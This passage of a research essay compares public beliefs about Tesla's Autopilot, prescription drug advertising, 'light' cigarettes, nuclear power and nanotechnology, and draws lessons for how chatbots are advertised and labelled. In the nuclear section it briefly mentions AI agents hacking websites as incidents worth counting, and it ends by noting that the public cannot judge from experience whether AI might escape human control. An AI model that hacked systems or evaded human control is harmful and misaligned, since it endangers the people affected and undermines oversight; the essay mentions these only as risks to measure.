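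Most drivers get no formal instruction in partial driving automation and learn by trial and error, according to the AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety's *Driving with Partial Driving Automation Systems* (2025). This is worrying if uneventful drives make people more confident in abilities the car lacks. The foundation's researchers therefore looked for training that people would use without being told to. They asked participants to drive a Ford Mustang Mach-E for 107 miles with its partial automation on, and left training materials in the car without telling anyone to use them.

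Half the drivers could watch a training video while parked. The other half could play short interactive lessons at set points along the route, and more than 80% of that group completed most or all of the lessons. The researchers measured only whether people used the training, so the study does not show whether it makes drivers' beliefs more accurate or their driving safer.

### California's case against Tesla

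From May 2021, Tesla's marketing in California used the terms "Autopilot" and "Full Self-Driving Capability" and described trips with "no action required by the person in the driver's seat". The state's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV), which licenses the companies that make and sell cars, said in *DMV Finds Tesla Violated California State Law* (2025) that the cars could not drive themselves when the advertisements appeared and still couldn't in December 2025.

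The DMV filed its accusations in November 2023. Tesla first argued that the agency had known about both names for years without objecting and was violating the company's right to free speech (Los Angeles Times, *Tesla's response to the DMV's false-advertising allegations*, 2023). After a hearing in July 2025, an administrative law judge ruled against Tesla, writing that the naming followed "a long but unlawful tradition of intentionally using ambiguity to mislead consumers" (Electrek, 2026).

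The judge proposed suspending Tesla's licences to make and sell cars for 30 days. In December 2025 the California DMV accepted the judge's findings but permanently shelved the manufacturing suspension, and gave Tesla 60 days to change its marketing or lose its dealer licence for a month. Tesla had already started calling the more advanced system "Full Self-Driving (Supervised)". On 17 February 2026 the DMV announced that Tesla had also stopped using "Autopilot" in its California marketing and would keep its licences (*Tesla Takes Corrective Action to Avoid DMV Suspension*, 2026).

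Tesla is still fighting the ruling. In a complaint dated four days before that announcement, it asked a Los Angeles court to overturn the "deeply flawed" order (Konnath, 2026, *Tesla Says Calif. DMV 'Baselessly' Called It A False Advertiser*). Tesla argues that the DMV never proved that consumers were misled, according to Electrek's *Tesla sues California DMV to reverse ‘Full Self-Driving’ false advertising ruling*. The IIHS survey is some evidence against this argument, since the name Autopilot led more people to think that unsafe behaviour was safe. But those drivers had never read Tesla's website or manual, which Tesla's customers could have read.

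### The Benavides verdict

On 25 April 2019 George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S in Key Largo, Florida, when he dropped his phone and bent to look for it. The car ran a stop sign at about 62 mph and hit a parked Chevrolet Tahoe. Naibel Benavides Leon, who was 22, and her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo, were standing beside the Tahoe. The crash killed her and badly injured him.

Her family and Angulo sued Tesla. In August 2025 a federal jury in Miami found Tesla 33% to blame and ordered it to pay $243 million, according to Bloomberg Law's *Tesla Must Pay $243 Million Over Fatal Autopilot Crash* (2025). Of this, $200 million was punitive damages, which are meant to punish a company rather than compensate its victims.

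Tesla argued that McGee alone caused the crash. It pointed to the owner's manual, which warns that its cars cannot drive themselves, and to messages on the car's screen telling drivers to keep their hands on the wheel. McGee also had his foot on the accelerator, which overrode the system. The *Brief of the Chamber of Commerce of the United States of America* (2026), which supports Tesla's appeal, adds that no car on sale in 2019 could have prevented the crash.

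The victims' lawyers criticized the name Autopilot, but their legal case was about the car's design and its warnings. Marquette University Law School's *Tesla to Face Jury Trial over Autopilot Defects* describes two alleged faults in the design. Drivers could switch Autopilot on where it wasn't meant to work, such as the two-lane road where McGee crashed. The car also monitored drivers' attention by sensing their hands on the steering wheel, and some owners fooled it by wedging an orange or water bottle into the wheel. A jury could find Tesla partly to blame on these grounds even if the name had misled nobody.

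Judge Beth Bloom upheld the verdict in February 2026, ruling that the trial evidence "more than supports" it, as Insurance Journal (2026) reports. Tesla appealed to the Eleventh Circuit, a federal appeals court. In July the attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia asked the court to throw out the judgment or at least reduce the punitive damages to three times the compensation, according to Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla’s $243M Autopilot crash verdict*. The appeal was still pending in August.

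### Tracing a crash to an advertisement

To blame a crash on marketing, an investigator would have to show that the driver saw the message, believed it and took a risk because of it. The last step is the hardest, because drivers reached for dropped phones long before cars could steer themselves, and McGee might have reached for his in an ordinary car too.

Even proving that buyers saw a marketing claim is hard. In a separate case, car buyers accuse Tesla of making false promises about self-driving, and Tesla has asked an appeals court to stop them from suing as a group. Tesla argues there is no evidence that they all saw the disputed statement on its website, according to Law360's *Tesla Asks 9th Circ. To Decertify 'Full Self-Driving' Ad Class*.

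Crash statistics don't yet settle the matter either. A sister organisation of IIHS collects data from insurers that cover about 85% of the US market, and it has compared claims for the Tesla Model S before and after Autopilot became available. But Tesla released other features at the same time, and Teoh notes that researchers struggle to tell which cars have partial automation and when drivers are using it. Comparing crashes before and after a company renames a system would be a better test, if nothing else changed. Tesla won't provide that test, because it ended Autopilot in the United States in January 2026 rather than renaming it.

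### What carries over to chatbots

People can know the general rule for using a machine and still be wrong about what it can do. Nearly every AutonoDrive driver knew that they had to stay alert, yet more than half believed the car had an ability it lacked. Similarly, most Americans know that chatbots make mistakes, but many think chatbots can tell truth from falsehood.

Confidence probably drifts upward among chatbot users too, because a user who never checks an answer, like a driver on a quiet freeway, sees nothing to contradict it. But participants in Morabito and colleagues' experiment who had been oversold on a chatbot did lower their opinion of it, perhaps because they could see for themselves that an acronym wasn't funny.

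A partially automated car has one task, and its maker can list the conditions in which it works, such as mapped highways with visible lane markings. Nobody can write such a list for a chatbot that people consult about tax, medicine and their marriages. A survey about a chatbot would need many more questions than Singer and Jenness asked. An advertiser can also truthfully praise the chatbot for one task while customers use it for another.

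A car's failures are also easier to see than a chatbot's. A driver notices within seconds when the car leaves its lane, and investigators can often establish whether the system was on, but a user may never discover that a chatbot invented a fact. Even so, half an hour of driving didn't correct people's beliefs. In another IIHS study, 80 volunteers watched videos of a Mercedes dashboard, and most struggled to understand what was happening when the cruise control had not yet detected the car ahead. If people miss failures that a dashboard displays, they will probably miss more of a chatbot's failures.

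US regulators also have less power over chatbot advertising than the DMV had over Tesla's. The DMV could threaten Tesla's licence to sell cars in California, and Tesla changed its wording within the 60 days. A company needs no such licence to sell a chatbot in the United States, and the FTC's cases against AI advertisers have mostly ended in orders and payments. Even the DMV took nearly five years from the start of the disputed advertising to get "Autopilot" out of Tesla's California marketing. AI companies replace their models within months, so a regulator that slow would be ruling on a chatbot that was no longer sold.

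## Evidence from drugs, cigarettes, nuclear power and nanotechnology

A drug company cannot sell a new medicine in the United States until the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has examined trials of how well it works and what harm it does. Researchers who study drug advertising can therefore compare what companies promise and what patients believe with an official record. Companies can sell chatbots without such a review, so researchers who study AI advertising mostly have no comparable record.

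### What drug advertisements leave out

The United States and New Zealand are the only countries that explicitly allow companies to advertise prescription drugs to the public. American television carried very few such commercials until 1997, because each one had to include every warning and side effect. That year, according to the campaign group Public Citizen, the FDA let companies give a short statement of the main risks and direct viewers elsewhere for the rest. Wang, Davis and colleagues (2026), in *Navigating the Prescription Drug Information System*, put spending on consumer advertising at $6 billion in 2016 and more than $10 billion in 2024.

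In *The Drug Facts Box*, Schwartz and Woloshin (2013) report that only 13% of the drug advertisements they examined in popular magazines gave any data on benefits, and those that did tended to exaggerate. One advertisement for the cholesterol drug Lipitor claimed that it "cuts the risk of stroke by nearly half". Over four years, 2.8% of people without the drug had a stroke, compared with 1.5% of those who took it. (Schwartz and Woloshin print the two percentages the other way round, evidently by mistake.) The claim is true, but readers can't tell from it that about 77 people would have to take Lipitor for four years to prevent one stroke.

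Television commercials for drugs also leave out important information. *Direct-to-Consumer Broadcast Advertisements for Pharmaceuticals* (Klara, Kim and Ross, 2018) examined 97 commercials from 2015 and 2016. About a quarter gave a number for the drug's benefits, and none gave one for its risks. *An Updated Analysis of Direct-to-Consumer Television Advertisements for Prescription Drugs* (Applequist and Ball, 2018) compared 61 commercials from 2016 with a sample from 2004. The average commercial grew from 52 to 67 seconds, but fewer explained who was at risk of the illness or how common it was. In the 2016 sample, 94% appealed to positive emotions, usually by showing a patient in a happy mood after taking the drug, and 58% showed people being physically active. Applequist and Ball note that their method can't show how viewers interpreted the commercials.

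Companies have a reason to leave figures for side effects out of drug advertisements. Wang and colleagues describe an experiment in which people who saw mock advertisements with prominent figures for a drug's severe side effects thought the drug was riskier and were less likely to consider using it. They also thought it was less effective, although side effects don't show how well a drug works. Accurate information about a product's dangers may therefore make people underestimate its abilities, and researchers who test warnings about AI should check for this effect.

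### The drug facts box

Lisa Schwartz, Steven Woloshin and Gilbert Welch designed a one-page table that lists what happened to patients who took a drug and to patients who didn't. They called it the drug facts box, and in 2009 they published two randomised trials of it. In both trials, a control group saw advertisements for two drugs with the usual small print, and the other group saw advertisements with facts boxes. The researchers invented the drug names but used real data.

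One trial, with 231 people, compared two heartburn drugs, one of which worked much better. The other, with 219 people, included a statin, which lowers cholesterol to prevent heart attacks. The table gives the percentage of each group, with figures from Schwartz and Woloshin, Wiencke's *Drug info boxes contain "just the facts, ma'am"*, and HealthDay's *Ads Featuring 'Drug Facts Box' Help Educate Consumers*.

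| Result | Facts box | Usual advertisement |
|---|---|---|
| Chose the better heartburn drug | 68 | 31 |
| Knew that it was "a lot more effective" | 70 | 8 |
| Knew that the two heartburn drugs had similar side effects | 80 | 38 |
| Judged the statin's benefit correctly | 72 | 9 |

In the control group of the statin trial, 65% of participants overestimated the drug's benefit by a factor of ten or more. The researchers knew the drug's true effect, so they could show that the box made people's beliefs more accurate. Most of the experiments on AI messages couldn't show whether the messages made beliefs more accurate.

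The control group never saw the benefit figures, so these trials mainly show that people do better with the facts than without them, not that a table is the best way to present them. Schwartz and Woloshin also had a stake in the result, since they had founded and held shares in a company, Informulary.

Brick, McDowell and Freeman (2020) independently tested the effect of the table format alone in *Risk communication in tables versus text*. They gave 2,305 people in the UK the same facts about antibiotics for ear infections or about flu vaccines, either in a table or in prose. Those who saw the table answered 79.6% of questions about the facts correctly, compared with 69.7% for those who read the prose. This gain is worthwhile but far smaller than the gaps in the 2009 trials, so most of the benefit of a facts box probably comes from including the numbers at all.

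People forgot most of what they had learned. When Brick and colleagues asked the same questions about six weeks later, without showing the facts again, the table group got 29.8% right and the prose group 27.7%. A facts box is therefore most useful when people are making the decision. The table also left people's choice of treatment unchanged, but this isn't evidence against it, because neither treatment was clearly better. In the heartburn trial one drug was better, so a change in people's choices was an improvement.

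About 8% of those who left comments also misread "out of 100" to mean that the researchers had studied only 100 people. Both groups felt about equally well informed (5.51 and 5.43 out of 7), although one understood the facts better. Asking people whether an AI label informed them would therefore be a poor test of the label.

### Is there a comparable fact for AI?

The closest match to a drug trial is an experiment that randomly assigns people to work with or without a chatbot, like the one in *The efficiency-gain illusion*. A facts box could list that experiment's estimate of the time saved on small tasks next to the much larger saving people expected.

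Companies more often publish benchmark scores, which resemble what drug researchers call surrogate outcomes. These are measurements that stand in for the results patients care about, such as cholesterol level in place of heart attacks. A model can score well on an exam without being much help to an accountant, just as a drug can improve a surrogate outcome without helping anyone live longer.

Schwartz and Woloshin report that a brief explanation of this problem helped people in a national trial with 2,944 participants. Among those who read an explanation, 71% chose a drug that reduced heart attacks over one that only lowered cholesterol, compared with 59% of those who didn't. The trial also found that 53% of people who read that new drugs have a shorter safety record chose an older, equally effective drug over a new one, compared with 34% of the others. Nobody has shown that a similar sentence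 beside an AI benchmark score would work, but it would be easy to try.

The official record on drugs also has gaps. According to Wang and colleagues, the FDA approved most new cancer drugs between 2006 and 2023 based on surrogate endpoints, and fewer than a third had evidence of longer survival. The FDA's reviewers still write down the trial results and their doubts about them, but these documents run to hundreds of pages and few patients see them.

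In 2013 Schwartz and Woloshin complained that the FDA wanted another three to five years to study facts boxes. In 2026 Wang and colleagues found that advertisers still rarely give numbers for benefits, and that the official guides for patients list side effects without showing how much the drug helps. The FDA now plans to stop companies from sending viewers elsewhere for the full risks. Experts quoted in RAPS's *Experts* say this could amount to a ban on television advertising. Good evidence for facts boxes was apparently not enough to get them adopted, even though a single regulator was in charge and already had the facts on file.

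### What happened after countries banned "light" cigarettes

Tobacco companies sold some cigarettes as "light", "mild" or "low tar", and many smokers wrongly took these words to mean less harmful. The tar figures came from smoking machines, and light cigarettes had low figures partly because tiny holes in the filter diluted the smoke with air. Smokers could take in more tar than the machines measured by puffing harder or covering the holes with their fingers. In 2001 the US National Cancer Institute concluded that lower tar figures had brought no meaningful benefit to public health. Wilson, Weerasekera and colleagues (2009), in *Misperceptions of "light" cigarettes abound*, stated that the smokers' belief contradicted the scientific evidence.

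The World Health Organization's tobacco treaty called on countries to deal with misleading labels, and many banned words such as "light", including Thailand in 2007. *Socioeconomic Differences in the Effectiveness of the Removal of the "Light" Descriptor* compared surveys of Thai smokers from 2006, 2008 and 2009. After the ban, fewer smokers believed that light cigarettes were less harmful or smoother. The belief about harm fell fastest among poorer and less educated smokers. The surveys can't separate the ban's effect from that of other changes in those years, such as any health campaigns.

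The improvement doesn't always last. *What do we know about the effects of exposure to ‘Low alcohol’*, a systematic review of labels on alcohol, food and tobacco, found two studies that measured smokers' beliefs before and after a national ban. False beliefs were less common after the ban in both studies, but in one they later returned to their original level.

One likely reason is that the cigarettes stayed the same. *The importance of the belief that “light” cigarettes are smoother in misperceptions* reports a 2010 telephone survey of 1,753 smokers in South Korea, a quarter of whom believed that light cigarettes were less harmful. The odds of believing this were about 45 times as high among smokers who found light cigarettes smoother on the throat and chest. One survey can't show which belief came first, and smokers who think a cigarette is safer may also notice less irritation. But if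 the smooth smoke misleads people, banning words such as “light” won't correct the belief. Manufacturers also found other signals, such as color names. In the United States, Marlboro Lights became Marlboro Gold.

Fluent writing may make a chatbot's answers seem more reliable, much as smooth smoke made cigarettes seem less harmful. Longer explanations made people more confident in an LLM's answers without helping them tell correct answers from incorrect ones. If a regulator banned misleading words from chatbot advertising, as California in effect did with "Autopilot", the chatbot's fluent writing could still mislead users.

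Researchers can mark some beliefs about AI as wrong as firmly as the one about light cigarettes. One is the belief that a chatbot finds its answers in a database, though web search has made this slightly less clear-cut. They can't judge the claim that chatbots are safe as firmly, because it covers too many dangers, and most of those lack anything like the decades of health records that settled the question for tobacco.

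### Nuclear power: when opinion and coverage part ways

In March 1979 a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. *Time* magazine put the plant on its cover with the headline "Nuclear Nightmare". Big Think's *Going Nuclear* describes how two frames came to dominate the news. In one, nuclear power was a technology that people had built and could no longer control. In the other, the problem was that the companies running the plants escaped proper public oversight. Both frames are now common in coverage of AI.

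News coverage does not fully explain the fall in American support for nuclear power, as the sociologists William Gamson and Andre Modigliani showed in *Media Discourse and Public Opinion on Nuclear Power* (1989). They compared polls with the competing ways of framing the issue in television news, news magazines, cartoons and opinion columns from 1945 onwards. Support had begun to fall before the Three Mile Island accident, and it partly recovered once the burst of publicity after the accident had died down. People were also more willing to support nuclear power in general than a plant near their own home, so poll results depended on which question was asked.

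Gamson and Modigliani thought the news mattered. In their account, journalists supply frames, which people combine with their own experience and what they hear from others. This is persuasive but hard to test. A researcher with half a dozen competing frames can find one to fit almost any movement in the polls, and there was no experiment that randomly assigned Americans to read about Three Mile Island.

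The warning still applies to AI, since polls taken just after a wave of alarming headlines may measure concern at a temporary peak. For example, the concern about AI ending the human race that YouGov measured in April 2023 had eased by the end of 2024. Measuring how the warnings of September 2026 affected opinion will require polls from well into 2027.

Researchers could have scored some of the public's beliefs about nuclear power for accuracy. President Carter's commission on the Three Mile Island accident concluded that the radiation released would have a negligible effect on people's physical health, so those who thought it had poisoned the area were probably wrong. The chance of a much worse accident was harder to establish. A 1975 government study had put it very low, but in January 1979, two months before the accident, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission withdrew its endorsement of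 the study's summary. Even this disputed estimate was better supported than today's figures for AI catastrophe, because engineers could add up the failure rates of pumps and valves. The closest AI equivalent of a failed valve is perhaps an agent hacking a website, and counting such incidents would be a first step towards a better estimate.

### Nanotechnology: balanced information that divided people

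Facts boxes are meant to bring people's views closer together by showing them the same facts. *Cultural cognition of the risks and benefits of nanotechnology* (2008), by the law professor Dan Kahan and colleagues, tested a similar idea about nanotechnology, the engineering of materials at the scale of billionths of a metre. This idea, the "familiarity hypothesis", is that support for nanotechnology will grow as people learn about it. Polls seemed to support it, since the few people who said they knew a lot about nanotechnology were much more likely than others to think its benefits outweighed its risks.

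The experiment had 1,862 participants. About 80% had heard little or nothing about nanotechnology, but 90% had an opinion on whether its risks outweighed its benefits, according to the team's research brief for the Pew Charitable Trusts (2009). Polls on any unfamiliar technology, including AI, may also record opinions from people who have heard little about it.

Some participants then read balanced information about the risks and benefits, which divided them according to their values and did not make them more favourable as a group. People with egalitarian or communitarian values, who tend to blame industry for inequality and environmental damage, saw mostly risks, while people who thought well of commerce leaned towards seeing benefits.

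Kahan also says in Pew Charitable Trusts' *Nanotechnology* (2008) that the pollsters "have been confusing cause with effect", because people who are already enthusiastic about technology learn about new inventions first. Frequent users of AI rate it more highly than other people do, but they too may have been enthusiastic about technology beforehand.

The experiment was limited because Kahan and colleagues could randomly assign the text but not people's values, which are correlated with income, politics and much else. The researchers also decided what counted as balanced, and a text that seems balanced to its writers may contain a stronger argument on one side. The same team later applied the theory to another technology in *Geoengineering and the Science Communication Environment*, but an independent replication would be stronger support.

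Nobody knew in 2008 whether nanotechnology's benefits would outweigh its risks, so the participants' answers couldn't be marked right or wrong as guesses about a statin could. Even so, if two groups start with the same estimate of a fact and move in opposite directions after reading the same text, at least one has moved away from the truth. But whether the benefits outweigh the risks is only partly a question of fact. Someone who cares more about new medicines can disagree with someone who cares more about polluted rivers without either being mistaken.

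Liberals and conservatives in the US have similarly diverged on AI. They were about equally worried about it ending humanity in 2023 but differed widely by September 2026. The same process could explain this, though politicians had also taken sides by then. Battiston and colleagues found that messages about AI and jobs instead brought optimists and pessimists closer together. The politicians in their study mostly argued one side, and the study grouped people by what they already expected from AI, which may explain the difference. Giving balanced information about AI to people grouped by their values would help settle the question.

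### Where the comparisons break down

A heartburn drug is the same chemical every year, so a facts box from 2009 stays accurate unless new trials find something different. Smokers likewise had years to correct a belief that remained false the whole time. An AI facts box with FrontierMath scores from late summer 2025 would have been badly out of date a year later. If readers trusted a label that nobody updated, their beliefs could end up less accurate than if they had seen no label. An AI label would need a date and the name of the exact model, and somebody would have to pay to repeat the tests.

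Drugs also come with a list of approved uses. The antipsychotic Abilify has several, and Schwartz and Woloshin propose a separate box for each. Their box for depression shows that adding Abilify to an antidepressant helped an extra 11% of patients and caused severe restlessness in an extra 21%. A chatbot's maker doesn't have to list its uses, so someone would first have to decide which ones get a box. It would make sense to start with the most common uses and those where a wrong answer does the most harm.

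Hardly anyone could check claims about reactors or nanoparticles themselves, so news coverage and people's values had more influence on their opinions. Chatbot users can check some claims, so their opinions of chatbots should depend less on the news than opinions of nuclear power did. Their experience can also mislead them, as it misled smokers. But people can't learn from using a chatbot to write a letter whether AI might one day escape human control. On that question they rely on news coverage and their own values, much as newspaper readers did when judging nuclear power in 1979.
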